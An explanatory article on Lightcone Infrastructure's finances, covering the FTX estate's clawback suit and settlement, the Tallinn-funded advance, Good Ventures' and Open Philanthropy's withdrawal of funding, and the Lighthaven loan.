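In June 2024, a month after the filing, Jason Wilson and Ali Winston wrote about the suit in the Guardian under the headline "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". Lighthaven had just hosted Manifest, a conference about prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. Some invited guests had defended eugenics or been accused of promoting scientific racism. The article covered both the suit and the conference, so many readers first heard about the clawback as part of an argument over who should speak at conferences.

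The magazine Quillette (2024) published a reply by a Manifest attendee, who took the article to mean that Bankman-Fried had given stolen money to Lightcone, which had used it to buy Lighthaven as a venue for such conferences. Nobody disputes that FTX funded Lightcone or that the estate wanted about $5 million back. The claim that the grants paid for the building is much weaker, because Tallinn's loan was enough to buy the hotel. Manifest also took place nineteen months after FTX failed, so FTX could not have funded it directly.

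Habryka replied after publication that "No FTX funds were used in the purchase of Lighthaven". Based on the estate's own figures, that appears accurate about the price, but it leaves out both the renovation, where FTX's money is most likely to have gone, and the help Lightcone got from FTX's deposit. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest*, accused the newspaper of "bizarre factual errors" and noted that it had corrected one of them.

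Some forum users defended the Guardian's treatment of the money. One commenter compared the article with the complaint, found that the article's statements about the hotel generally matched, and argued that a newspaper may report serious allegations in a public court case without first auditing the defendant's accounts. Another replied that the headline stated the connection as a fact, that Habryka's denial came only in the tenth paragraph even after the corrections, and that readers had to reach about the fiftieth to learn that he had offered evidence. The criticism of the layout seems fair, since most people do not read that far and few know how little a plaintiff has to prove before filing a complaint.

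The commenters also disagreed about whether the Guardian had given Habryka a proper chance to respond, since he did not answer until the article was out. If the newspaper had written to him but the message had not reached him, its reporters would have had no reason to draw conclusions from his silence, because people often decline to comment during a lawsuit.

The commenter who had checked the article against the complaint warned that neither side was a neutral source on the hotel. The estate stood to gain by connecting FTX's money to a valuable building, and Lightcone by denying the connection. CFAR's bank records for the autumn of 2022 would have shown how much of the October grant went to the builders, and the estate would have had the right to request them if the case had continued.

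## The settlement and the advance that paid for it

Sometime between mid-July and the end of November 2024, Lightcone agreed to settle the case by paying the FTX estate $1.7 million, about a third of what the estate had sued for. Lightcone did not have that much money, so Jaan Tallinn and SFC, the parent organization of SFF, paid the sum as an advance on Tallinn's future grants to Lightcone. Tallinn then began withholding half of each new grant.

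### The offer the estate turned down

Lightcone offered to settle before the estate sued. Habryka described the offer on the Effective Altruism Forum, and it was apparently $700,000 out of $900,000 in reserves. A commenter who knew bankruptcy law put it at about 17.5 cents on the dollar, which is $700,000 divided by the $4 million in grants. The estate rejected the offer and made no counteroffer.

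Habryka did not say when he made the offer. If CFAR first answered the estate after the October 2023 request for records, which Keely (2023) also reported in *FTX Seeks Records From Effective Altruism-Tied Org In Ch. 11*, Lightcone made the offer between that month and the filing of the suit in May 2024. Lightcone had been in the red until about the third quarter of 2023, so most of the $900,000 probably came from donors who gave after FTX had collapsed. Habryka also said the offer was larger than any amount his funders could conceivably be said to have given him for a settlement.

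The estate may have had a good reason to refuse. The commenter asked whether accepting the money would have required it to give up its claims against CFAR and the hotel company. Habryka declined to answer, but said that the estate addressed all its letters to CFAR and did not distinguish between the charity and its projects. A deal that released Lightcone but not CFAR would therefore have made little legal sense. If the offer covered everyone, the estate would have had to give up any claim on CFAR's assets and the hotel in return for $700,000.

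The size of the claim also made the estate less likely to settle cheaply. According to the *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate's lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell listed more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies and started with the large ones. Few recipients had received as much as Lightcone. The estate sued Lightcone six months before November 2024, when, according to Molly White's newsletter on the crypto industry, it filed over thirty suits within a few days, several against nonprofits and political committees.

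### The settlement and what the defence cost

Habryka has published the amount of the settlement but not its date or text. PacerMonitor last updated its copy of the docket on 2 July 2024, when the court had scheduled a first conference for 17 July. Lever reported a 16 July request to dismiss the suit, so Lightcone was still contesting it then. By the start of December, Lightcone's online fundraising appeal described the suit as over.

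The estate presumably released CFAR and the hotel company as well as Lightcone, since Habryka treated the whole matter as finished. He didn't say what happened to the $1 million deposit. If the title company still held it and sent it to the estate, the estate would have recovered $2.7 million of the $4.9 million it had claimed.

The $1.7 million settlement was $1 million more than Lightcone's first offer and nearly twice its reserves at the time of that offer. Lightcone also spent about 15 per cent of the FTX grants on legal fees, or roughly $585,000 if the grants totalled $3.9 million. On that total, the settlement and fees together cost almost $2.3 million, or 59 per cent of the grants.

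The settlement and legal fees together cost Lightcone about $1.6 million less than the $3.9 million it would have paid to return the grants in full. They cost much more than Lightcone would have paid if the estate had accepted the first offer. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the estate would have accepted an amount in between in early 2024, before most of the legal bills arrived.

By Habryka's account, the defence also took up most of his energy for a year. He had wanted to build a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, and jokingly called the plan "FHI of the West". The suit made Lightcone a poor home for new projects, since anything in the same legal entity might have been exposed to the estate's claims, so he put the idea aside until the case was over. The separate corporation he had set up in 2022 for future projects went unused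 for the same reason. In his late 2024 appeal, he named the suit as one reason Lightcone had been worse than usual at changing its strategy over the previous two years.

### What other grantees paid

Effective Ventures gave back a much larger share of its FTX money than Lightcone did. Its American arm had received about $22.5 million from FTX in 2022 and about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019. It agreed to return all of the 2022 money, and the estate gave up its claim to the older money, so Effective Ventures repaid 89 per cent of the total. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers working on threats to humanity's survival, also went through settlement proceedings over returning FTX money. A commenter on its announcement of the outcome thought BERI had made a good decision ethically and strategically.

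Lightcone paid back 44 per cent of its grants. The settlement with Effective Ventures counts against the simplest explanation, that Lightcone had a better legal case. Both charities had received FTX money in 2022 and faced the same law. The estate dropped only weak claims against Effective Ventures, over payments made in 2018. Those payments were more than four years old when FTX went bankrupt, and it would have been harder to show that FTX's companies were already insolvent in 2018. The estate had no such old claims against Lightcone to bargain over.

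The two charities differed much more in what they could pay. When Habryka posted about the Effective Ventures settlement, Effective Ventures replied that it had already secured the funding, would not use new donations, and would not require any of its projects to contribute more. It did not name the source of the funding. A charity in that position has little reason to risk a trial, especially if it wants to protect its reputation. Lightcone had asked Open Philanthropy for settlement money in 2023, but Open Philanthropy refused.

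The estate's position can be illustrated with made-up odds. If it thought it had a 50 per cent chance of winning the full $3.9 million and expected to spend $250,000 on the case, a trial would be worth $1.7 million to it ($1.95 million minus $250,000). If it was instead 90 per cent sure of winning but thought that Lightcone and CFAR could pay only about $2.2 million, a trial would be worth almost the same. The settlement amount therefore can't show whether the estate doubted its legal case or its ability to collect.

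Lightcone's known assets favour the second explanation. It had reserves of about $900,000 before the suit and, by late 2024, a debt-free building worth about $1 million, which together come close to what the estate accepted. The campus was worth little to the estate because Tallinn's company had lent $20 million against it. This estimate leaves out CFAR's assets, which the estate could also have pursued, and the estate may not have known what the smaller building was worth.

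Other organizations also settled after the estate had sued them, or had the suits against them dismissed. In January 2024 the estate asked the court to approve a $16 million settlement of a suit over donations (Wittenberg 2024, *FTX Strikes $16M Deal To End Donations Clawback Suit*). In July 2025 it agreed to dismiss six suits over about $28.75 million in political donations, most of which had gone to Republican-aligned groups (Law360 2025). These outcomes don't show that Lightcone could have held out for a better deal, because a plaintiff may dismiss a suit because the defendant has paid, and political committees can offer defences that a charity can't. Goodly Labs, a nonprofit that did hold out, was still fighting most of the estate's claims in 2026.

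Habryka prefers to say that Lightcone "ended up giving" the estate the $1.7 million, since "returning" isn't quite the right word. His wording is accurate because Lightcone had spent the FTX money long before, and the $1.7 million came from somebody else.

### How Tallinn and SFC advanced the money

Tallinn and SFC provided the whole $1.7 million. Habryka calls the arrangement a "virtual" advance against possible future donations. Tallinn expects to donate only half of what SFF's recommenders, or similar programmes, propose that he give to Lightcone. He expects to keep the other half, which Habryka describes as "garnished", until he has kept a total of $1.29 million.

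The advance was much less risky for Lightcone than a bank loan would have been. As Habryka describes it, Lightcone repays only out of grants that it would otherwise have received from Tallinn, so if SFF's recommenders stopped recommending Lightcone, there would be no grants to withhold. Habryka mentions no interest or repayment deadline. Tallinn and SFC get no cash back. They recover the advance by giving Lightcone less later, which leaves them more to give to other organizations.

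Lightcone therefore has to make up only 76 per cent of what Tallinn and SFC paid. Habryka attributes this to "complicated dynamics in the settlement negotiations" and the conversations around them, after which Tallinn thought the smaller amount was fairer, but he doesn't explain further. Perhaps Tallinn and SFC had some influence on the final price and did not want Lightcone to bear all of the consequences, but this is a guess. The remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift.

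Tallinn also had money at stake in the outcome. His company Slimrock had lent the $20 million for the hotel, and the hotel's owner was one of the defendants. A judgement against that owner could have tied up the building and made it harder for Lightcone to pay interest on the loan. The loan alone gave Tallinn a reason to want a quick settlement, though his long record of grants to Lightcone suggests that he cared about the organization too.

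For example, if SFF's recommenders propose $1 million for Lightcone and Tallinn accepts, he pays Lightcone $500,000 and counts the other $500,000 towards the $1.29 million. That leaves $790,000 to withhold. Lightcone clears the balance once the recommendations total $2.58 million, half of which it will have received. After that, it receives every recommendation in full.

The arrangement affected Lightcone's budget more than its balance sheet. Lightcone had lost the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, and its one remaining large funder, SFF, was now worth half as much to it. Habryka roughly estimated that each of the three had provided a third of Lightcone's funding in 2022. By that estimate, SFF's share fell to a sixth, and the other sixth paid for work that Lightcone had originally done with an FTX grant. This overstates the loss, since SFF's actual share was smaller, but the loss still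 hurt because Lightcone had fewer other funders.

### The halved match and the remaining balance

A year later the withholding also reduced SFF's offer to match other people's donations. Lightcone Infrastructure had applied for a 25 per cent match, which would have brought in $650,000 on $2.6 million in donations. Half of this went towards the advance, so the match that Lightcone announced in its appeal for 2026, published in late 2025, was 12.5 per cent on donations of up to $2.6 million, or at most $325,000.

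Donors lost less from this than the lower rate suggests. A $100 gift brought Lightcone $12.50 in matching cash and reduced the amount still to be withheld by another $12.50. Lightcone would get the second $12.50 later, as long as SFF continued to recommend Lightcone after the balance reached zero. A donor who expected that could still treat the match as 25 per cent, with half of it delayed.

Lightcone has not published the remaining balance, but the appeal for 2026 allows a rough estimate. Habryka wrote that if Lightcone met its fundraising target, it would be "very close" to receiving SFF's recommendations in full. Tallinn would have withheld another $325,000 if the match had been fully used, so the balance before the fundraiser must have been somewhat more than that. If "very close" meant less than $100,000 would be left, the balance in late 2025 was between $325,000 and $425,000, and Tallinn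 had already withheld between $865,000 and $965,000.

SFF's grant records allow a partial check of this estimate. Longterm Wiki's *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV* (2026), a database record copied from SFF's list, shows $513,500 from Tallinn to Lightcone in the 2024 round. If that is what the recommenders proposed, Tallinn withheld about $257,000. If it is what Lightcone received after the halving, he withheld $513,500. To match the estimate, he would then have had to withhold another $350,000 to $710,000 during 2025 and pay Lightcone the same amount. That is plausible, since money from SFF helped Lightcone make an overdue $1 million interest payment in mid-2025. If the arrangement did not yet apply to the 2024 round, he must have withheld the whole amount in 2025, which would have required SFF to recommend at least $1.7 million for Lightcone that year.

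Lightcone's donation page on Every.org showed $1,458,355 in August 2026. If SFF matched all of that and nothing else, Tallinn withheld about $182,000 more.

| Stage | Withheld at this stage | Left to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement, 2024 | – | $1,290,000 |
| Up to late 2025 (inferred) | $865,000 to $965,000 | $325,000 to $425,000 |
| Match on $1.46 million of donations (inferred) | about $182,000 | about $143,000 to $243,000 |

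The actual balance after the fundraiser was probably lower, because Lightcone asks large donors to give in other ways to avoid the website's fees, and SFF may have matched those gifts too. A single SFF recommendation of less than $500,000 in 2026 would have cleared even a balance at the top of the range. The withholding may therefore already be over, but neither Lightcone nor SFF seems to have confirmed this.

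## How Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone

While the FTX estate was pursuing Lightcone for money, Lightcone was losing its largest regular funder. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy stopped supporting most of Lightcone's work outside LessWrong. In June 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for the grants, announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which ended the support for LessWrong too. Lightcone's fundraising appeals mostly describe the 2024 decision, but the 2023 decision is harder to reconcile with Habryka's view that Lightcone lost its funders for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

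### The grants of October 2023

In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million over two years as general support, and its entry for the grant mentioned both LessWrong and the shared offices. Thirteen months later it recommended $2.96 million over two years, about a third less. Its entry for these later grants lists $2.59 million for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", and a $370,000 exit grant for everything else. An exit grant is a last payment that gives an organization time to replace a departing funder.

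The larger part comes to about $1.3 million a year. Habryka later wrote that LessWrong spends more than $1 million a year, so Open Philanthropy was still offering enough to cover most or all of the website's costs. The exit grant was supposed to ease the costs of Lightcone's other work, which by then included Lighthaven. At $370,000, it was less than half of the $800,000 that Lightcone expected to spend on the campus's upkeep in 2024, before any interest on the loan.

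Open Philanthropy's entry gives no reason for the exit. The only explanation comes from Habryka, in June 2024 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He said that he had applied about 14 months earlier and that, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy's staff told him "out of the blue" that they did not want to fund any project except LessWrong. He said he had still been expecting to explain Lightcone's plans, and that they had never asked what the other projects would cost. His best guess was that they had rejected those projects at an early stage or never considered them properly.

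The dates in this account fit the published record. Fourteen months before June 2024 was April 2023, and six months after that was October 2023, the award date in Good Ventures' entry, *Lightcone Infrastructure*. His summary is a little too strong, since the grant also covered exploratory work on new projects. Lightcone was in the red for most of the wait.

Habryka thought Open Philanthropy's staff objected mainly to his grantmaking work, meaning SFF's software and Lightspeed Grants. He had designed Lightspeed so that donors other than Jaan Tallinn could use a similar system. He got "the strong sense" that Open Philanthropy considered both a waste of time and money, and he said that its staff and people close to them had discouraged him from this work for years.

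Another commenter defended the staff's refusal to pay for the tools. The commenter argued that it seemed natural for Tallinn to pay, since he already wanted to make large donations, and that money from Open Philanthropy would not have made the system any more independent. Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and running costs, and had never wanted Open Philanthropy's money to give away. But he conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to think Tallinn was better placed to pay.

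This does not explain why Open Philanthropy also stopped funding Lighthaven, a much larger project. The staff may have thought that a venue with paying customers and a $20 million loan from Tallinn's company did not need their support, or they may have worried about how a campus in a former hotel would look. One commenter assumed that Open Philanthropy didn't fund things like Lighthaven "for maybe-optics-ish reasons". Nobody from Open Philanthropy has confirmed either explanation. In the same year, Open Philanthropy also refused to give Lightcone money to repay FTX's creditors.

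The published entries do not give payment dates, so it is also unclear when the money arrived. If Open Philanthropy had paid the 2023 grants evenly over two years from the award date, it would still have owed almost $1.4 million in late 2024. But Lightcone then had about $200,000 in the bank and said it was no longer getting any money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy may have paid most of the grants early, or the two years may have started before the award, perhaps when Habryka applied.

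### The announcement of June 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would keep increasing its giving in its existing fields but leave several "sub-causes", and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. The sub-causes accounted for less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. Good Ventures had already told the grantees directly affected, and it apologized to them. It said that working on so many subjects had "stretched us too thin", because engaging with each one took its leaders a lot of time and energy, and that they wanted to focus on work in which they felt "more bought in".

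The statement included admissions that later helped Lightcone's case. Good Ventures said its decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities for impact. It also said it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, posted the news on the Effective Altruism Forum. He apologized for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it. He said his staff would now need a stronger case before recommending a grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. He called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks, and asked other donors to come forward.

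This changed how the two organizations worked together. Until then, a grantee who convinced Open Philanthropy's staff could expect funding. Dustin Moskovitz wrote in a comment on Berger's post that he had deferred to the staff "for a really long time, until it became too much".

Neither organization published a list of the areas Good Ventures was leaving. Berger gave one example of a field it did not plan to enter, digital minds, which studies whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Commenters inferred other affected areas from what grantees had told them, including the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, replied to a later forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* It had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work on invertebrates and wild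 animals over the previous 18 months. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, had agreed to support its insect research through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It thought it had probably lost significant money for digital minds research as well.

When commenters asked for more detail, Moskovitz refused. He said people used any extra information as "additional attack surface area", and later explained that he meant attacks from effective altruists who wanted to argue about where the boundaries should be. His refusal made it harder for other donors to help, since they couldn't easily tell which subjects were short of money.

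Neither statement mentions the subject that mattered to Lightcone, "rationality community building", which is Habryka's term for work that supports the rationalist community as such, including its websites, events and meeting places. Habryka, who had received an email about the new policy, wrote in Lightcone's late 2024 appeal that Open Philanthropy could not make grants through Good Ventures to a project that did almost any amount of this work, even if it was only a fraction of the project's activity and there was a strong case for funding the project on other grounds. He found the exact limits confusing and thought the people involved were still working them out, but considered Lightcone "solidly out".

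The 2024 rule was much harsher than the 2023 decision on organizations that served more than one group. In 2023, Open Philanthropy had considered LessWrong separately from the rest of Lightcone and kept funding it. Under the 2024 rule, LessWrong's usefulness to AI researchers no longer counted, because Lightcone also served rationalists.

The change was small for Good Ventures, as the percentages in its statement suggested. Lightcone's grants had come under Open Philanthropy's programme for people working on global catastrophic risks, and everything Good Ventures dropped there amounted to less than a tenth of that programme's spending. But Open Philanthropy had been the largest of Lightcone's three main funders.

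### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz spent hours replying to comments under Berger's post, many of them Habryka's, and gave much more detail than the official statement did. His reasons overlapped, and he objected when readers reduced them to a fear of bad publicity.

He felt responsible for whatever his money supported. He said he did not want to keep waking up to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then learn that he had paid for it. He also doubted that putting more people between himself and the grantee would prevent this. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible.

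Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco, where many people resented him because they thought he supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for Boudin. In 2019 his foundation had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. A public statement explaining this helped only a little.

He also said that he had less energy, attention and political influence to spare than money. Supporting national political campaigns in 2024 made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in that work enough to accept the stress. He was less convinced about insect welfare, which took attention he could have given to chickens, cows and pigs. It cost little money, but the number of small areas like it kept growing. Each had seemed affordable when he considered only the grant, and he admitted that he had failed to predict how the demands on him would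 add up.

Reputation was also a factor. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were concerned about their public image, or about work that was "weird" in a way that might harm them. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, but that the harm also extended to effective altruism as a whole. For example, he feared that research on digital minds would make people think worries about AI safety were about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He later withdrew the reply because he felt nearly everyone had misread it. He had taken Habryka's guess to cover more than public image, and he called "PR risk" too narrow a description of his reasons.

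Many rationalists value "decoupling", which means judging a claim separately from the person who makes it and the people or ideas associated with it. Moskovitz complained that rationalists were the ones actively making room for deliberately provocative material, even in other people's spaces. He was replying to a commenter who had argued that LessWrong had no more of it than the Effective Altruism Forum did, and he pointed to a post from the previous week as a stark example. He wrote that he could not control which norms effective altruists chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it". Elsewhere in the thread, he said that the rationalist community seemed to welcome people with the most fringe opinions as long as they held at least one contrarian view that was true.

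The commenter guessed that Moskovitz was thinking of Manifest, the prediction market conference at Lighthaven that the Guardian criticized that month, and objected that it was hardly more of a rationalist event than an effective altruist one. Moskovitz did not say in his reply that he had been thinking of Manifest. Good Ventures had also notified its grantees before the announcement, so the decision must have been underway for some time.

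Moskovitz said that he and his colleagues had first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem", but he could not tell from his initial impression of a grant whether he would later regret it. He could not get to know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust people there by default. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement about them enough to rely on it. So he used "broad strokes" and left the areas where he had little conviction and expected the most pain.

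Moskovitz said he generally believed the subjects he was leaving were "all valuable (in expectation anyway)". He still preferred to give up some value rather than remain responsible for the rationalist community, "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning that he expected its overall effect to be good.

### Habryka's case against the rule

Habryka argued that Berger's post misleadingly presented the change as a reduction in the number of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained one of Good Ventures' main priorities, and still could not get a grant. He called the policy a blacklist of "various specific methods, associations or conclusions" among people who shared Good Ventures' aims. He asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone's work reduced the risk from AI, or to evaluate it himself if he had time. Habryka wrote that if Moskovitz was right about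 the rationalists' faults, those faults would show up as a lack of impact.

Moskovitz first took the word "blacklist" as an accusation of lying. After he explained why he needed broad strokes, Habryka thanked him and said he would not have called the post dishonest, though it could have described the policy more clearly. By the end they largely agreed that Good Ventures had excluded a community without assessing each organization in it, because Moskovitz thought individual assessments had failed.

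Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed more deeply about what a platform's funder is responsible for. Habryka said that a properly working platform will practically always give space to people its creators find despicable. He found many LessWrong users despicable in various ways, but thought his job was to let readers judge them for themselves. If he is right, a donor who is unwilling to fund a platform for anyone he loathes can fund almost no open forum. Moskovitz did not try to refute this. He said he had long taken for granted that he would not live by Habryka's values, and was only trying to get back to living by his own.

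A donor is entitled to that choice, and Moskovitz never claimed that the rule would produce the most good. But Habryka fairly objected that Good Ventures was spending heavily to bring people into AI safety while withdrawing funding from the places where they talked to each other and corrected mistakes. He thought a funder who does this shares the blame if the discussion gets worse, just as a manager who hires too fast and neglects training shares the blame for what the new staff do.

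It's also uncertain whether the withdrawal protected anyone's reputation. One commenter said that most of the bad press about effective altruism over the previous year had concerned areas that Good Ventures would continue to fund, such as extinction risk from AI. Another pointed out that newspapers still called Lighthaven an effective altruist venue whether or not Open Philanthropy paid for it. Moskovitz replied to the first that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations. He expected to have fewer things to answer for, though he did not expect criticism to stop.

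Habryka thought the policy would also lose the movement support, because unusual ideas had attracted donors such as Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that Open Philanthropy's grants had led these donors to get involved. All three have given money to Lightcone, so they evidently do not share his aversion, but that does not mean his money attracted them.

Habryka said in the same thread that he believed the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world", and that he expected most readers to disagree. Moskovitz suggested that Habryka might treat the episode as evidence about how his ideas struck people whose support he wanted. Habryka agreed that he should change his mind somewhat in response.

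Habryka's complaint about relying on a single funder was stronger. He had tried for years to bring in more donors through SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and Open Philanthropy had declined to help and discouraged him from trying. Now its chief executive was warning that the field depended too much on one donor. Moskovitz said he was sorry if the staff had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time everyone had lost. When FTX appeared, Moskovitz had thought the field was on its way to having many funders. Lightcone had so few alternatives in 2024 because Open Philanthropy had declined the year before to fund the programme Lightcone had built to attract new donors.

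### Whether any funder had lowered its opinion

In Lightcone Infrastructure's late 2024 appeal, Habryka claimed that none of its past funders had "updated against the cost-effectiveness of our operations". He had the impression that people at Open Philanthropy, SFF and the FTX Future Fund had come to think more highly of Lightcone, but could no longer recommend funding it, mostly for reasons unrelated to its results. This was important to his case, since new donors might otherwise have assumed that experienced grantmakers had left because the work was poor.

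The evidence on LessWrong supports him. Open Philanthropy was still paying for the site in October 2023, and Good Ventures said that its later decision did not reflect the value of the work it dropped. Moskovitz told Habryka that many people at Open Philanthropy "definitely agree with you" and wanted to keep working with him. In a comment under the appeal, Open Philanthropy grantmaker Eli Rose called LessWrong's past effect strongly positive and said he expected this to continue at least into the medium term. He thought many readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options for a donation. Rose's praise carries some weight because he said he felt no personal debt to LessWrong and had historically felt less at home with its style.

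For Lightcone's other work, the claim is doubtful. Open Philanthropy paid for the offices in 2022 and a year later gave an exit grant for everything outside LessWrong and new projects. Five months before the appeal, Habryka said that Open Philanthropy's staff seemed to think his grantmaking work was a waste of time and money, which is a judgement about cost-effectiveness.

Habryka's statement that no funder had updated against Lightcone can be defended as literally true if the staff had always thought little of his work on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, since the offices they had supported were closed by the time of the exit grant. But a donor who read it would not have guessed that one of the largest funders had declined to continue most of Lightcone's programmes. Elsewhere in the appeal Habryka was more careful, writing that most of the relevant staff thought LessWrong "very much worth funding"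 and the other efforts "at least promising". Rose said that he had no strong view on the merits of the other projects, and he was sceptical of some of the new ones that Habryka hoped to start.

Open Philanthropy's own survey gives a possible reason for treating LessWrong differently. In 2023 it repeated its 2020 survey of people doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, with about 350 respondents. It asked them about a long list of influences, then asked which four were most important. About 40 named LessWrong, not counting Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, and about 15 named the rest of Lightcone. 80,000 Hours led with about 125. Habryka divided these counts by rough budgets and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone as a whole, 6.4 for 80,000 Hours and 3.6 for the main effective altruism conferences. He warned that this was "an abuse of numbers".

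His figure combines two different results. If LessWrong accounted for $1 million of Lightcone's roughly $2.3 million in annual spending, it received about 11 mentions per million dollars, while Lightcone's other work received just over three, about the same as the conferences. The split of the budget is a guess, and the offices had existed for only a year or two, so the survey may have undercounted their influence. Still, based on these results, a grantmaker could have decided to keep funding LessWrong and drop the rest without changing their opinion of either.

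Another possibility is that Moskovitz's concerns had already affected the 2023 decision. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) introduces a podcast interview in which Habryka dated Moskovitz's greater concern about his reputation to "around mid 2023 or early 2024". The earlier date falls within the six months Habryka spent waiting for an answer. Moskovitz's remark that he had started with a scalpel also suggests he was removing individual grants before he settled on a general rule, and the exit grant could have been one of those cuts. In that case the exit would be weak evidence of what the staff thought of Lighthaven. But nobody involved has made that connection publicly, and in June 2024 Habryka was blaming the staff.

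The table compares the two decisions.

| | October 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Open Philanthropy, as far as is known | Good Ventures |
| What lost support | Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and new projects | All of Lightcone, including LessWrong |
| Published reason | None | Too many subjects for its leaders' time and energy |
| Reasons given informally | Habryka thought the staff saw his grantmaking work as a waste | Moskovitz named responsibility, limited attention, reputation and distrust of rationalist norms |
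| Did anyone assess Lightcone's results? | Perhaps, though Habryka doubted that the staff had properly considered the other projects | No, according to both Moskovitz's account and Rose's |

If Good Ventures had left the choice to Open Philanthropy's staff, they might have renewed LessWrong's funding at the old level or reduced it again. Rose wrote that because of Good Ventures' decision, his team never decided "whether & how much" to continue funding Lightcone, and that he was not sure what they would have decided. He had also guessed that the benefit of extra money falls off faster at LessWrong than at many other grantees, though he was unsure how much faster.

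Habryka was therefore right that Lightcone did not lose its last support from Open Philanthropy because of poor results, since nobody had finished assessing them. But Moskovitz's reasons were not only reputational. He also disagreed with how earlier grants in the community had turned out and objected to the community's norms. These are judgements about the community's work, although they are little evidence of how many researchers LessWrong has helped.

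### Coefficient Giving and the exclusion since 2025

An October 2025 update to *An update from Good Ventures* said that Good Ventures had relaxed some of its limits. Good Ventures would now consider recommendations on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of proposals in a few other areas.

| Subject | Position in 2024 | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | No plans to fund it | Open to recommendations |
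| Right-of-centre AI policy | Apparently limited | Wider range, case by case |
| Broad strategy about humanity's future | Apparently limited | Wider range, case by case |
| Farmed invertebrates and wild animals | Good Ventures leaves | Not mentioned |
| Rationality community building | Good Ventures leaves | Not mentioned |

The third subject is close to the research institute that Habryka had hoped to build as a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute. The change would help Lightcone only if Good Ventures also stopped excluding organizations that support the rationalist community. Otherwise, only others could get a grant for such an institute.

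Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving the following month. It said in its December newsletter that the new name better reflected its work as a funder and adviser for many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the previous amount, and increased its total giving by over 50 per cent.

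This opened another possible route to funding for Lightcone. Good Ventures' rule covers its own money, and Berger had said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy was open to paying for the dropped subjects if another funder wanted to. But an anonymous commenter was reasonably confident that Open Philanthropy's leaders had told staff they were no longer doing certain work, without suggesting that the staff look for another donor. Habryka also doubted that a new donor could use Open Philanthropy to fund things Moskovitz disliked, because outsiders would still associate the grants with him and the staff would know it. He thought a new donor with more than about $200 million would do better to hire some of the staff away into a separate organization. Moskovitz disagreed. He wanted Open Philanthropy to have several important donors and said he would be happy to leave its board.

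There is no sign that the new donors' money has reached Lightcone. Habryka wrote in December 2025 that some kind of blacklist still seemed to be in force. He said the Coefficient Giving staff who evaluate Lightcone thought it was probably still highly cost-effective, but could not recommend a grant because of their funders' political and reputational concerns. This is his account of other people's opinions, and Rose's more cautious comment from a year earlier remains the best public evidence of what any of them thinks. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures appears to have announced a change of policy towards Lightcone in 2026, and in August Lightcone was still collecting donations from the public for its running costs.

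## Running costs, the Lighthaven loan and the cuts of 2023 and 2024

Lightcone shrank after losing its main funders, but it still owed $1 million in interest every November on the loan it had used to buy Lighthaven. Closing a programme or paying staff less did not reduce that interest, and in late 2024 Lightcone could not pay it on time.

### The purchase, the renovation and the loan

Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million on the renovation. Habryka later put the cost at $7 million to $8 million in a comment, but that included $1.2 million for the debt-free building next door. He wrote that water and mould damage had pushed the cost to around the 85th percentile of his estimates. The loan covered $3.5 million of the work, and he said that most of the remaining $3 million came from SFF and Open Philanthropy. If so, FTX paid little of the renovation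 cost directly.

By late 2024 the campus had also lost about $1.5 million on operations. Keeping the Lightcone Offices open instead would have cost around $2 million over the same period, and Habryka estimated that the campus had cost about $2.5 million more in total than the offices would have. The estimate assumes that the property is worth the $20 million that Lightcone owes on it. He thought a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel would discard most of the improvements and pay perhaps $15 million, but that another operator could host many weddings and corporate events there, and he conceded that reasonable people could disagree about the value. At either price, Lightcone would have nothing left from a sale after repaying the lender.

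A LessWrong user asked about Tallinn's company Slimrock in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte Ltd and how are they related*. Habryka confirmed in reply that Tallinn had made the loan, in the amounts given in the FTX estate's complaint.

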